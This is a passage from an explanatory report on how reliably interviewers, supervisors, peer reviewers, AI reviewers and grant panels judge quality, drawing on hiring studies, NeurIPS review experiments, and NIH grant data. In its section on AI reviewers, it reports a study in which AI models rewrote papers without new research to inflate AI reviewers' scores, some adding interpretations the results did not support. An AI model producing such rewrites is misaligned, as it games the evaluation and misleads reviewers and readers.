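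Jabarian cautions that AI interviewers currently suit high-volume, structured roles best. The experiment covered one company and one kind of job, and it measured retention over only a month. After the experiment ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company.

*Better Together* (2025) reports two other field experiments, on a recruitment platform where an AI model interviewed candidates before recruiters drew up a shortlist. Candidates shortlisted with the help of the AI interviews passed a final human interview more often than those shortlisted from CVs alone, by 17.5 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in the other. The final interviewers did not know how each candidate had been shortlisted. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 20-point difference could be due to chance. More importantly, both experiments measured success by another interview, so they show that an AI interview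 can help predict whom a human interviewer will like, but not that those people will do the job better.

### Does the interviewer need to be able?

Psychologists have long looked for the traits of a "good judge" of other people. In a typical study, participants watch recorded interviews and rate the candidates' personalities, and researchers compare the ratings with personality tests or with the opinions of people who know the candidates well. More intelligent participants tend to be somewhat more accurate, and so do those who better understand how traits show up in behaviour. Employers could use these findings to choose interviewers, but the studies mostly test whether people can judge traits such as an engineer's conscientiousness, not whether they can recognise that her designs are better than their own.

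Sackett and colleagues cite a 1987 review of assessment centres, where candidates spend a day or more on simulated tasks. The review found that teams containing both psychologists and managers made more valid judgments than teams of only one or the other. Managers presumably know more about the work and psychologists more about assessing people, but the review did not test either group's ability to do the job.

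Hardly any hiring research measures the capability gap. Dana's interviewers were the candidates' fellow students, and the recruiters in the Philippines were hiring for entry-level jobs, so these evaluators were probably at least as capable as most of the people they judged. Kuncel's experts knew the jobs, but nobody recorded whether they could have done those jobs better than the candidates. Sackett's table averages validities across settings where the gap could have been large, small or negative.

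A board hiring a specialist therefore cannot assume its interviews will have a validity of 0.42, or even 0.19. Its members may have as much trouble recognising a good technical answer as the weak graders in Kruger and Dunning's study had recognising good grammar.

Other methods depend much less on who uses them. Anyone with the answer key can mark a multiple-choice test of job knowledge, provided that a competent person wrote both. Empirically keyed biodata don't require anyone to understand why certain answers predict good performance. But to use them, the employer needs records of many earlier employees in similar jobs, which a company hiring its first cryptographer does not have.

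### Supervisors as the yardstick

Most of these validities use supervisors' ratings as the measure of job performance, and supervisors are evaluators too. Two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlate about 0.61 in non-managerial jobs and 0.46 in managerial ones, according to a review that Sackett and colleagues cite. An older review similarly found less agreement in complex jobs than in simple ones. Supervisors therefore agree least in the jobs where a capability gap is most likely to matter.

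Researchers correct for this disagreement by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, for example, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.32. The correction adjusts for random errors, such as those caused by one supervisor's bad mood, but not for mistakes that supervisors share with one another and with the people who did the hiring.

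Suppose interviewers' ratings correlate only 0.2 with ability but 0.5 with a confident manner. Supervisors know the employees better, so their ratings correlate 0.6 with ability, but they also correlate 0.4 with confidence. If confidence and ability are unrelated, and the two sets of ratings have nothing else in common, then:

measured validity = (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.32

The interviews appear to have a validity of 0.32, although their correlation with ability is 0.2. Most of the apparent success comes from the weakness that interviewers and supervisors share. This bias can also make a good method look worse than it is. For example, a job knowledge test may identify someone who understands the work better than her supervisor, who then mistakes her unfamiliar methods for errors and rates her poorly.

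Direct measures of output avoid this problem. In a study of supermarket cashiers, the number of items they processed per minute in one week correlated 0.80 with the number in another, which makes it a much more reliable criterion than a supervisor's opinion. In the 1980s, researchers working with the US Army had soldiers carry out tasks such as repairing a broken radio, while trained observers marked on a checklist which steps they did correctly. Somebody has to know the right steps to write such a checklist, so a company can't write one for a scientist it hires to solve a problem that nobody else has been able to solve.

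## How reliably does peer review find the best papers?

Scientists often have to judge work that nobody has done before, so they have no set answers to check it against. They rely on peer review, in which other researchers in the field assess a paper before publication. At a journal, an editor first rejects manuscripts that don't seem worth reviewing (desk rejection). Outside experts review the rest and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, and the editor then decides. The leading computer science conferences also publish full papers and carry as much prestige as journals. At these conferences, several reviewers score each paper, the authors reply, the reviewers discuss it, and an area chair recommends a decision to more senior organisers.

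Authors and reviewers are largely the same people. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some authors had to review in return for submitting to ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference. The average capability gap between authors and reviewers should therefore be small, though it is probably larger for the best papers. None of the studies below measured this gap.

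### The same papers, two committees

In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, tested how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. They randomly chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and had two separate committees review each one. The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26 per cent (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but they had only 22 in common.

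The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found that the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23 per cent. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35 per cent. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent if both had chosen at random. The 23 per cent figure slightly understates disagreement, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 27 per cent.

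Many of these papers were borderline. Area chairs and their seniors saw the other committee's reviews, and in 48 per cent of responses they said that the paper could have gone either way. They stood by their own committee's decision in 45 per cent and preferred the other's in only 7 per cent. However, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions on 24 papers. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

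Rates of disagreement seem similar at more recent conferences. Feilian Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public review scores to estimate that two committees would have disagreed 20 to 25 per cent of the time at ICLR, another machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. The rate showed no clear trend, even though submissions grew about 24-fold. The method somewhat underestimated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

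### Why weak papers are easier to identify

The two committees' average scores in 2021 correlated 0.59. If their errors were independent, each committee's score correlated about 0.77 (the square root of 0.59) with whatever quality both were responding to. We can use this to work out how often a committee would recognise papers of different quality, assuming that quality and scores follow a normal distribution and the committee accepts the top 23 per cent:

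| Papers, by true quality | What the committee does | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Worst quarter | Accepts them | Under 1% |
| Worst half | Accepts them | About 4% |
| Best 23% | Accepts them | About 63% |
| Best 3% | Accepts them | About 92% |
| Best 3% | Puts them in its own top 3% | About 41% |

A very weak paper is accepted only if the reviewers make a large error in its favour. Small errors are enough to change the order of papers near the top, and many more papers fall just below the acceptance threshold than above it. Review scores can therefore be good enough to draw up a shortlist but unreliable for choosing the best paper on it.

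The model predicts that two committees would share about 51 per cent of the papers they accept, close to the 49 per cent in the experiment. It overestimates agreement on the top papers, the few accepted papers that NeurIPS highlights with talks called orals and spotlights. One committee chose 29 papers for these talks and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only 3, or about 11 per cent, while the model predicts about 25 per cent. The numbers are small, and organisers also choose talks for their interest to a broad audience, so the two committees may have been looking for different things.

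Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices. An employer who hires only people with several papers at top conferences has the same problem, especially with young researchers who have had few chances to publish.

The 0.77 describes how well a committee measures what reviewers agree on, which may not be merit. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly if both scored papers by counting their references.

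### Did the scores predict citations?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. They used the logarithm of the citation counts so that a few famous papers would not dominate the results. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations was only 0.05, which could easily be chance. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, where the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

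The researchers concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Some of the difference comes from range restriction, because the accepted papers' scores were bunched together at the top. If scores had a validity of 0.3 across all submissions, the correlation under the normal model would be about 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.15 among accepted ones. The actual correlation among accepted papers was 0.05, about two standard errors below 0.15, which is weak evidence that the scores were especially uninformative at the top. The comparison also leaves out 584 rejected papers that the researchers couldn't trace, which might have changed the result.

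The reviewers had separately rated whether each paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, these ratings had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. A committee that wants influential work may do better by asking reviewers about influence directly than by asking for an overall score.

### What became of rejected manuscripts

Journals provide a harder test of whether reviewers can recognise exceptional work. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. On average, the journals judged well. Manuscripts with worse reviews later received fewer citations, and desk-rejected manuscripts received fewer than those rejected after review.

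But the journals had rejected all 14 of the manuscripts that went on to receive the most citations, 12 of them without review. Elite journals reject most submissions, and a lottery that accepted one manuscript in twenty would also have rejected all 14 about half the time. If editors had recognised exceptional work well enough to give each of these manuscripts even a 30 per cent chance of acceptance, they would have rejected all 14 less than 1 per cent of the time. Authors may have improved their manuscripts after the rejection, so the editors may have seen weaker versions than the ones that were later cited. Citing the study, EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), a summary from an association of science editors, warns that methods that raise the average quality of published papers may also increase the risk of rejecting outstanding ones.

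Other studies also suggest that peer review selects better papers on average. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that articles in a social simulation journal averaged 34.4 citations, while manuscripts that it rejected and other journals published averaged 13.7. Part of that gap could arise because people may cite a paper more if it is in a well-known journal. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reduces this problem by comparing rejected manuscripts with other papers in the journals that eventually published them. The rejected manuscripts received about 40 per cent as many citations as the median paper in those journals.

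### Are citations a fair test?

Researchers can cite a paper because its topic is popular, its authors are famous or its method is convenient. Citations also don't measure a paper's use in industry or public policy. *Is novel research worth doing?* warns that early citation counts may understate the influence of novel work, which people sometimes take years to recognise.

These faults affect the findings differently. Random noise in citations weakens every correlation with them, so the NeurIPS scores may have predicted merit better than 0.05 suggests. But citations to the accepted papers were not pure noise, because they correlated 0.25 with reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. If papers in prestigious journals attract extra citations, the journals' decisions look better than they were. That would be a reason to doubt the gap between 34.4 and 13.7, but it would make the 14 rejected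 medical papers more impressive, because they were cited more than every paper in the sample that the three journals had accepted. The finding that the NeurIPS committees disagreed is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on citations.

A more serious objection is that reviewers weren't trying to predict citations. NeurIPS asked them to consider soundness and clarity as well as originality and importance, so a careful paper on a minor question could deserve a high score but get few citations. The low correlation is therefore better evidence that reviewers can't pick the most influential papers than that they can't judge papers by the conference's criteria.

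Papers may have no single correct ranking. In a 2021 survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, NeurIPS authors ranked their own papers by scientific contribution. Co-authors ranking papers they had written together disagreed roughly a third of the time. They presumably knew the papers better than any reviewer did, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain all the disagreement between committees.

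### A Nobel laureate's name

Reviewers who are unsure about a paper may look at who wrote it. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, but the manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

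| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings on more specific questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. Personal loyalty is an unlikely explanation, because few of the reviewers can have known Smith and the authors would not learn who had reviewed their paper. The researchers think reviewers assumed that a famous economist's paper was good.

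An author's famous name is a kind of track record, but the editor can already see it. Reviewers who recommend a paper because of the name give the editor little independent evidence about the paper, much like the guru's followers in Goldman's example.

The experiment used only one paper, so the effect may be smaller for papers that are clearly good or clearly bad. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* provides weaker evidence, but from many more papers, by comparing 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its papers if reviewers could see authors' names, though the conferences may have differed in other ways.

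Hiding authors' names removes this bias but not the noise in reviewers' judgements. Of Huber's 110 reviewers who saw no name, 48 per cent recommended rejection, so two of them picked at random would have disagreed about rejecting the paper about half the time. NeurIPS also hides authors' names from reviewers, and its committees still disagreed on about half of the papers they accepted.

### Do more expert reviewers choose better?

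None of these studies compared the accuracy of senior and junior reviewers, or of specialists and people from neighbouring fields. The nearest evidence is the correlation of 0.25 between reviewers' confidence and later citations. NeurIPS told reviewers to base their confidence on how well they knew the related work and how carefully they had checked the details, so their confidence partly reflects expertise.

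Papers whose reviewers felt confident later attracted more citations, but this doesn't show that confident reviewers scored papers more accurately. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing caused both the confidence and the citations, because it makes reviewers surer of themselves and later helps readers. The two committees' confidence in reviewing the same papers correlated at 0.39, even though the reviewers were different people, which supports this explanation.

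The medical journals had experienced editors but still rejected the most-cited manuscripts, most of them by the editors' decision alone. Siler and colleagues did not compare these editors with less experienced ones, so their study cannot show whether experience helped.

### AI reviewers

Conferences have recently begun using AI models as reviewers, partly because they receive more papers than people can review carefully. In late 2025, the AAAI conference gave 22,977 papers an AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI reviews cost less than $1 per paper. In a survey, authors and committee members rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage was in identifying technical errors, but respondents also thought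 the AI reviews were more likely to contain errors and to focus too much on minor points.

The organisers tested the system on 783 errors that an AI model had planted in published papers. The system caught 64 per cent of them, compared with 43 per cent when the organisers simply asked a model for a review. It did best on errors of correctness (76 per cent) and worst on errors concerning a paper's significance (45 per cent). Human reviewers did not take the same test, but Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only 1 of 79 human reviews noticed a planted flaw, so 64 per cent may be far better than people would manage. The test did not measure how often the system objected to something that was right.

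AI models seem less able to judge importance. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o score papers from 2024 finance conferences. Papers that it scored one standard deviation higher were 44 per cent more likely to appear in a top finance journal within two years. Its ratings of correctness and clarity predicted publication, but its ratings of originality and significance did not. GPT-5 showed the same pattern. But only about 18 of the 276 papers reached a top journal, so the study could have missed a modest ability to judge importance. Newer models are also more capable than both GPT-4o and GPT-5.

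*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI reviewers at ICLR 2026, where a detector classified about a fifth of the reviews as fully AI-generated. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average score from human reviewers about 82 per cent of the time, and from AI reviewers about 71 per cent of the time. The comparison probably favours human reviewers somewhat, because most papers are likely to have had more human scores than AI scores to average.

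Two other studies suggest that AI models, like human committees, are better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three AI models scored accepted ICLR papers higher than rejected ones but could not tell the papers chosen for talks from other accepted papers. *PaperScorer* (2026) reports that leading models reliably recognised only the lowest-rated papers, and that even models trained to predict acceptance were near chance on papers with middling ratings. Human committees often disagree about such papers too, so a model could judge quality well and still fail these tests.

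Adding more AI reviewers may not help much, because they tend to judge papers similarly. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. But Lu and colleagues cite a system tuned on earlier ICLR reviews that agreed with a human reviewer about as well as two human reviewers agreed with each other.

Authors can also exploit what AI reviewers have in common. Baumann and colleagues gave AI models 60 papers, along with an AI review of each, and told them to rewrite the papers without doing any new research. This cost about $0.25 per paper and raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The rewritten papers used more words such as "robust" and "consistent", and some contained new interpretations that the results did not support. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers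 would also have scored the rewritten papers higher. But authors rarely know which people will review their paper, whereas they can test draft after draft on an AI model before submitting if they know the conference uses it.

Some organisers therefore use AI models only to decide which papers people should read. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) describes how this worked at Agents4Science, a venue for papers written mainly by AI agents. Three AI reviewers scored 253 papers, and the 79 with the best average scores went to human experts, who accepted 48. The experts did not see the AI reviews, so they could reject a weak paper that the models had overrated, but they could not accept a good paper among the 174 that the AI scores had eliminated.

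## How well do grant panels pick the most productive research?

Journal reviewers judge a finished paper, but a grant panel judges a promise. An applicant describes research she hasn't done yet, and the panel has to guess whether the idea will work and whether she can carry it out. Much of the best evidence on how well panels guess comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and its main research grant, the R01. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, describes how the NIH turned reviewers' scores into decisions about these grants, which were worth $1.7 million each on average:

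1. The NIH sent each application to a panel of working scientists. Up to three of them read it closely and scored it.
2. The panel rejected the weakest third to half of the applications without discussing them.
3. It discussed the rest, and every member then scored each one anonymously.
4. The NIH averaged these scores and converted the average into a percentile, the share of applications to the same panel that had done better. Low percentiles are therefore good.
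5. The NIH institute responsible for the topic funded applications in order, starting with the best, until its money ran out. The worst percentile it funded was the payline.

With a payline at the 10th percentile, an application at the 9th is funded and one at the 11th usually isn't, so panels have to rank good applications as well as reject bad ones. The panellists work in or near the applicants' fields, so the average gap in capability between them and the applicants is probably small, but none of the NIH studies measured it.

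### Do reviewers agree about the same application?

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, imitated NIH review with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, all for projects that the NIH had eventually funded. They estimated the reliability of a single reviewer's score at zero, with a margin of error reaching 0.14. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on who the reviewer was than on the research proposed.

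One of the researchers explained in Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was consistent in how he turned the weaknesses he found into a score, but that different reviewers did this differently. Discussion brought members of the same panel closer together, but it didn't bring different panels closer to each other. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels.

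In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) warn against concluding that grant review is arbitrary, because the applications in Pier's study were all fairly good and range restriction lowers measured reliability as well as validity. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities, one reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34, and the average of three had a reliability of 0.61. When Erosheva and colleagues left out roughly the worst 30 per cent of applications, their estimate of reliability fell to about zero.

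That drop exaggerates the effect, because they measured agreement on the same scores they used to rank the applications. Suppose instead that three reviewers choose the top 18 per cent and new reviewers then score those. If scores are normally distributed, a new reviewer's reliability should be about 0.2, or somewhat less if the first choice was more reliable than three reviewers' scores usually are. Range restriction therefore explains much, though perhaps not all, of Pier's result.

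Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used a larger and more varied sample in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*. They asked 412 scientists to review 48 applications, with about 26 scientists reviewing each. The NIH had funded half of the applications on first submission and had rejected the other half, funding them only after revision.

| Applications | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of three reviewers' average |
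|---|---|---|
| 25 for projects that won funding (Pier and colleagues) | 0 | 0 |
| 48, half of them successful at the first attempt (Forscher and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 2,076 of all qualities (Erosheva and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.61 |

If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *n* reviewers is:

*n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

By Forscher's figures, a panel would need 12 reviewers per application to score it with a reliability of even 0.5, and at least 17 to rate the importance of the proposed research that reliably. Reviewers agreed most about the applicant, possibly because they can count her papers and past grants.

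Studies of other funders have found more agreement between reviewers. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement in a large European Union scheme. The funders use different scales and procedures and receive different mixes of good and bad applications, so these figures don't show that Norwegian reviewers are better than American ones.

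Expertise does not seem to increase agreement among reviewers. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject would agree more than general panel members, but the experts disagreed slightly more. Pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82 per cent of the weaker applications and only 33 to 35 per cent of the top ones, whether their expertise was high or low. Experts may disagree because each notices different flaws, in which case their average could still be more accurate than that of non-experts. Researchers have to look at what the grants produced to find out.

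### Did better scores lead to more productive research?

In 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published an analysis of more than 130,000 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers each grant produced and the citations to those papers, though citations are an imperfect criterion here, as they are for journals. They compared grants that the same panel scored in the same year, and controlled for the applicants' earlier papers, grants, careers and institutions.

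Even so, a score 10 percentile points worse was associated with about 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer papers, so panels had learned something from the applications that they could not have learned from a CV. The difference was greater for exceptional work, where a score 10 points worse was associated with 22 per cent fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1 per cent.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because some grants in the original sample had scores too weak to be funded in 2016, when paylines seldom went above the 20th percentile and were around the 10th at some institutes. Among the grants they kept, scores accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation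 in output, a correlation of roughly 0.09. In a random pair of one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have had the better score only about 54 per cent of the time. Of the grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17 per cent produced no citations.

Both findings can be right, because citations vary widely between grants. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample led to 291 citations, but the median was 116 and the standard deviation was 574. Fang and colleagues' figures imply that a score 10 percentile points worse goes with about 96 fewer citations, which is a third of the average but only a sixth of a standard deviation. The scores are therefore very useful to an agency that funds thousands of grants, but of very little use to an official choosing between two applications.

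The two teams' findings also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Li and Agha found that scores were most informative among the very best applications, and Fang and colleagues found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better had significantly more citations than the rest. They saw no significant difference between neighbouring percentiles from 3 to 20, but with about 5,000 grants at each percentile and so much variation in citations, they could easily have missed a difference of 10 citations, the average difference per percentile point.

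### What the rejected applications might have shown

Both analyses included only funded grants, so they leave out most of the applicants a panel judges. Li and Agha had a good reason to exclude rejected applicants, who produce less partly because they weren't funded.

The usual correction for range restriction would raise Fang's correlation from 0.09 to about 0.4 across all applications. But it assumes that citations keep falling by the same amount with every percentile point, which is impossible because they would reach zero at around the 40th percentile. The true correlation is probably between 0.09 and 0.4, but we can't determine where from data on funded grants.

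The few funded grants with bad scores don't show how rejected applications would have done. About 1 per cent of the grants Li and Agha studied had scored worse than the 50th percentile, and among these, worse scores went with *more* citations. But officials had made exceptions to fund them, presumably because they saw some promise that the panel had missed, so these grants may not be typical of applications with the same scores.

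### Specialists are harsher critics

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on whether the closeness of an evaluator's own work to a proposal affects the score they give it. A US medical school had invited short proposals for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease and received 150. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists, only some of whom had published on the disease, and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

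Here the evaluators were probably more capable than the applicants. They had published 101 papers on average, about ten times as many as the applicants had.

The researchers measured how close an evaluator was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's papers. The closest evaluators scored a proposal about 0.9 points lower than the most distant ones did, after adjusting for how generous each evaluator was and how good the other evaluators thought the proposal was. When the researchers ranked the 150 proposals by the closest evaluators' scores instead of everyone's, proposals moved by an average of about 32 places.

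Boudreau and colleagues think that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field because specialists notice more problems. Marking down rivals seems a less likely explanation, since the effect was about the same for nearly all evaluators and rose steadily with closeness instead of jumping for the nearest competitors. If specialists do notice more problems, a proposal is at a disadvantage when its reviewers know the subject better than a competing proposal's reviewers do. A funder could reduce this unfairness by giving every proposal a similar mix of specialists and outsiders.

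The experiment can't show whose scores were more accurate, because nobody measured the proposals' true quality. But distant evaluators' scores were no more spread out than close evaluators' scores, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that outsiders' scores are just noisier versions of specialists' scores. A less expert panel's main fault here may have been missing flaws, which fits the earlier evidence that people give too much credit on matters where they have no opinion of their own.

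Boudreau and colleagues also measured novelty, as the share of keyword pairs in a proposal that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored worse. The evidence for this penalty is weaker because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to ideas. The evidence comes from the proposals written inside the university, and the size of the penalty depends heavily on the statistical controls. With controls for topic, applicant and presentation, the difference between the least and most novel proposals was about 2.7 points. Without any controls, it was a quarter of a point and could easily have been due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that the most novel ideas may also have been worse on average.

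Showing evaluators one another's scores may make a panel more cautious. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators scored 97 projects and could revise their scores after seeing others. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. Sharing scores would tend to hurt a project that most members like but one dislikes, and unusual ideas may often divide a panel this way.

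### What insiders know and whom they favour

A specialist who knows the applicants may favour some of them. Li tried to separate this favouritism from the specialist's better knowledge, using almost 100,000 NIH applications.

Insiders' knowledge and favouritism have different effects. Suppose a panel of outsiders would fund 30 per cent of strong applications and 10 per cent of weak ones. Insiders who knew more but had no favourites might fund 36 per cent of the strong and 4 per cent of the weak, which helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones. Insiders who played favourites but knew no more than the outsiders might fund 35 per cent of the strong and 15 per cent of the weak, which helps both groups.

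To measure this, Li had to solve two problems:

- **Judging rejected applications.** Applicants for R01 grants have often nearly finished the research they propose, and many publish it even if the NIH turns them down. Li searched for papers by the same applicant that matched the application's title and came out too soon for the grant to have affected them. She used the citations to these papers as a measure of the application's quality.
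- **Separating connections from merit.** Li counted a reviewer as connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited her in the previous five years. But good scientists get more citations, so connected applicants may simply be better. Panels had permanent members, who served for four years, and temporary ones, who had similar qualifications but less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting whom the same number of panellists had cited, but different numbers of *permanent* ones.

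Each extra permanent member of an NIH panel who was connected to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in the application's quality. Some of this was bias, but panels also judged applications more accurately when a permanent member worked in the applicant's area. The correlation between their judgements and the quality of the applications was more than 50 per cent higher in these cases. If panels had ignored connections, losing both the bias and the knowledge, the quality of the research the NIH supported would have fallen by 2 to 3 per cent.

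These numbers come from the 2013 draft. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The method would also miss good ideas that applicants abandoned after a rejection, because those ideas led to no papers.

The 2 to 3 per cent doesn't include the effects on people who never apply. Li pointed out in Love's *When the Experts Are Biased* that a researcher who expects a panel to be biased against her field has less reason to prepare a good application. In an interview with the American Economic Association, she added that students from minorities or rural institutions might avoid a field that looks like a club. A funder that keeps insiders on its panels for a small gain in quality could lose more than that over a generation, but nobody has measured this.

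In Li's study, reviewers helped applicants close to them, while in Boudreau's, specialists marked down proposals close to their own work. A likely reason is that Boudreau's evaluators didn't know whose proposals they were reading. Li's NIH reviewers did, and Li counted them as close to an applicant if they had cited that applicant. Scientists may be hard on ideas in their own field but kind to the people they know there. If so, a funder could keep specialists' criticism and reduce their favouritism by hiding names in the first round. This would also hide applicants' track records, which the funder could reveal in a later round.

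### Drawing lots

If scores barely distinguish between good applications, a funder can use a partial lottery. Reviewers remove the weak applications, the funder may accept the clearly strongest, and a random draw decides among the rest. Fang and colleagues suggested a simpler version, in which NIH reviewers would identify the top 20 per cent of applications and the agency would draw lots among all of them. Pier and her co-authors also recommend a lottery after weaker proposals are removed, although Pier said they were not calling peer review flawed, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*.

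The number of citations lost to a lottery depends on how wide a band goes into the draw. Suppose there is money for half the applications in the top 20 per cent. Funding the best-scoring half would give an average percentile of about 5, and a lottery among all of them would give 10. At 9.6 citations per point, the lottery would mean about 48 fewer citations per grant, or a sixth of the average. If the funder accepted everything up to the 8th percentile and drew lots only between the 8th and the 12th, the loss would be about 10 citations for each grant awarded by lot, and none for the rest. The evidence that scores are most informative at the very top is another reason to fund the strongest applications outright.

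Several funders already use lotteries. New Zealand's Health Research Council was an early example. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes an Austrian Science Fund scheme for risky ideas that has run since 2019. The fund's board screens anonymous proposals, an international jury decides which of the rest deserve funding, and the final choice is partly random.

The British Academy introduced a lottery in 2022 for its small grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences, and extended the trial to another scheme in autumn 2024. Every application that meets a quality threshold goes into the draw. The academy wanted to reduce its assessors' excessive workload and the risk of unconscious bias. Many more scholars from ethnic minorities have since applied and won, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority,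 junior scholars* (2025). About 500 more people a year applied after the change, which improves access but gives assessors more to read and lowers each applicant's chance of winning.

A German funder, the Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, held a lottery first and reviewed only the applications that were drawn. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) reports that women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter. The researchers behind the finding say the approach can also cut costs.

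A lottery-first system is as likely to throw out good applications as bad ones, but giving the remaining applications more reviewers could make up for most of the loss. In the ten-candidate example, a panel with a validity of 0.4 chooses someone 0.62 standard deviations above average. If a draw first removes five of the ten, that falls to 0.46. With half as many applications to read, the panel could give each one six reviewers instead of three. Using Forscher's reliability figures, this would raise the validity to about 0.52 and the result to 0.60.

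These results show who applied and who won, but not whether lotteries led to better or worse research. Most come from comparing a scheme before and after a change, when other things may have changed too. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries*, a guide from a coalition for reforming research assessment, says the effects of lotteries remain "largely unknown".

There are also arguments against drawing lots at all. Li and Agha's results imply that a lottery throws away real information, even if only a little per application. Reviewers might provide more if funders asked them a better question. Erosheva and colleagues note that NIH reviewers score each application against the full range of possible ones, which may encourage them to focus on spotting bad applications, and suggest asking separate reviewers to compare the top applications directly. A funder could also pay for more reviewers per application,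 though 12 for each would be a heavy burden.

A lottery also can't help proposals that reviewers have screened out beforehand. If reviewers undervalue very novel proposals, many of these will fall below the threshold for entering the draw. Lowering the threshold would let more of them in, but it would also let in more bad proposals and attract people who wouldn't have applied before.

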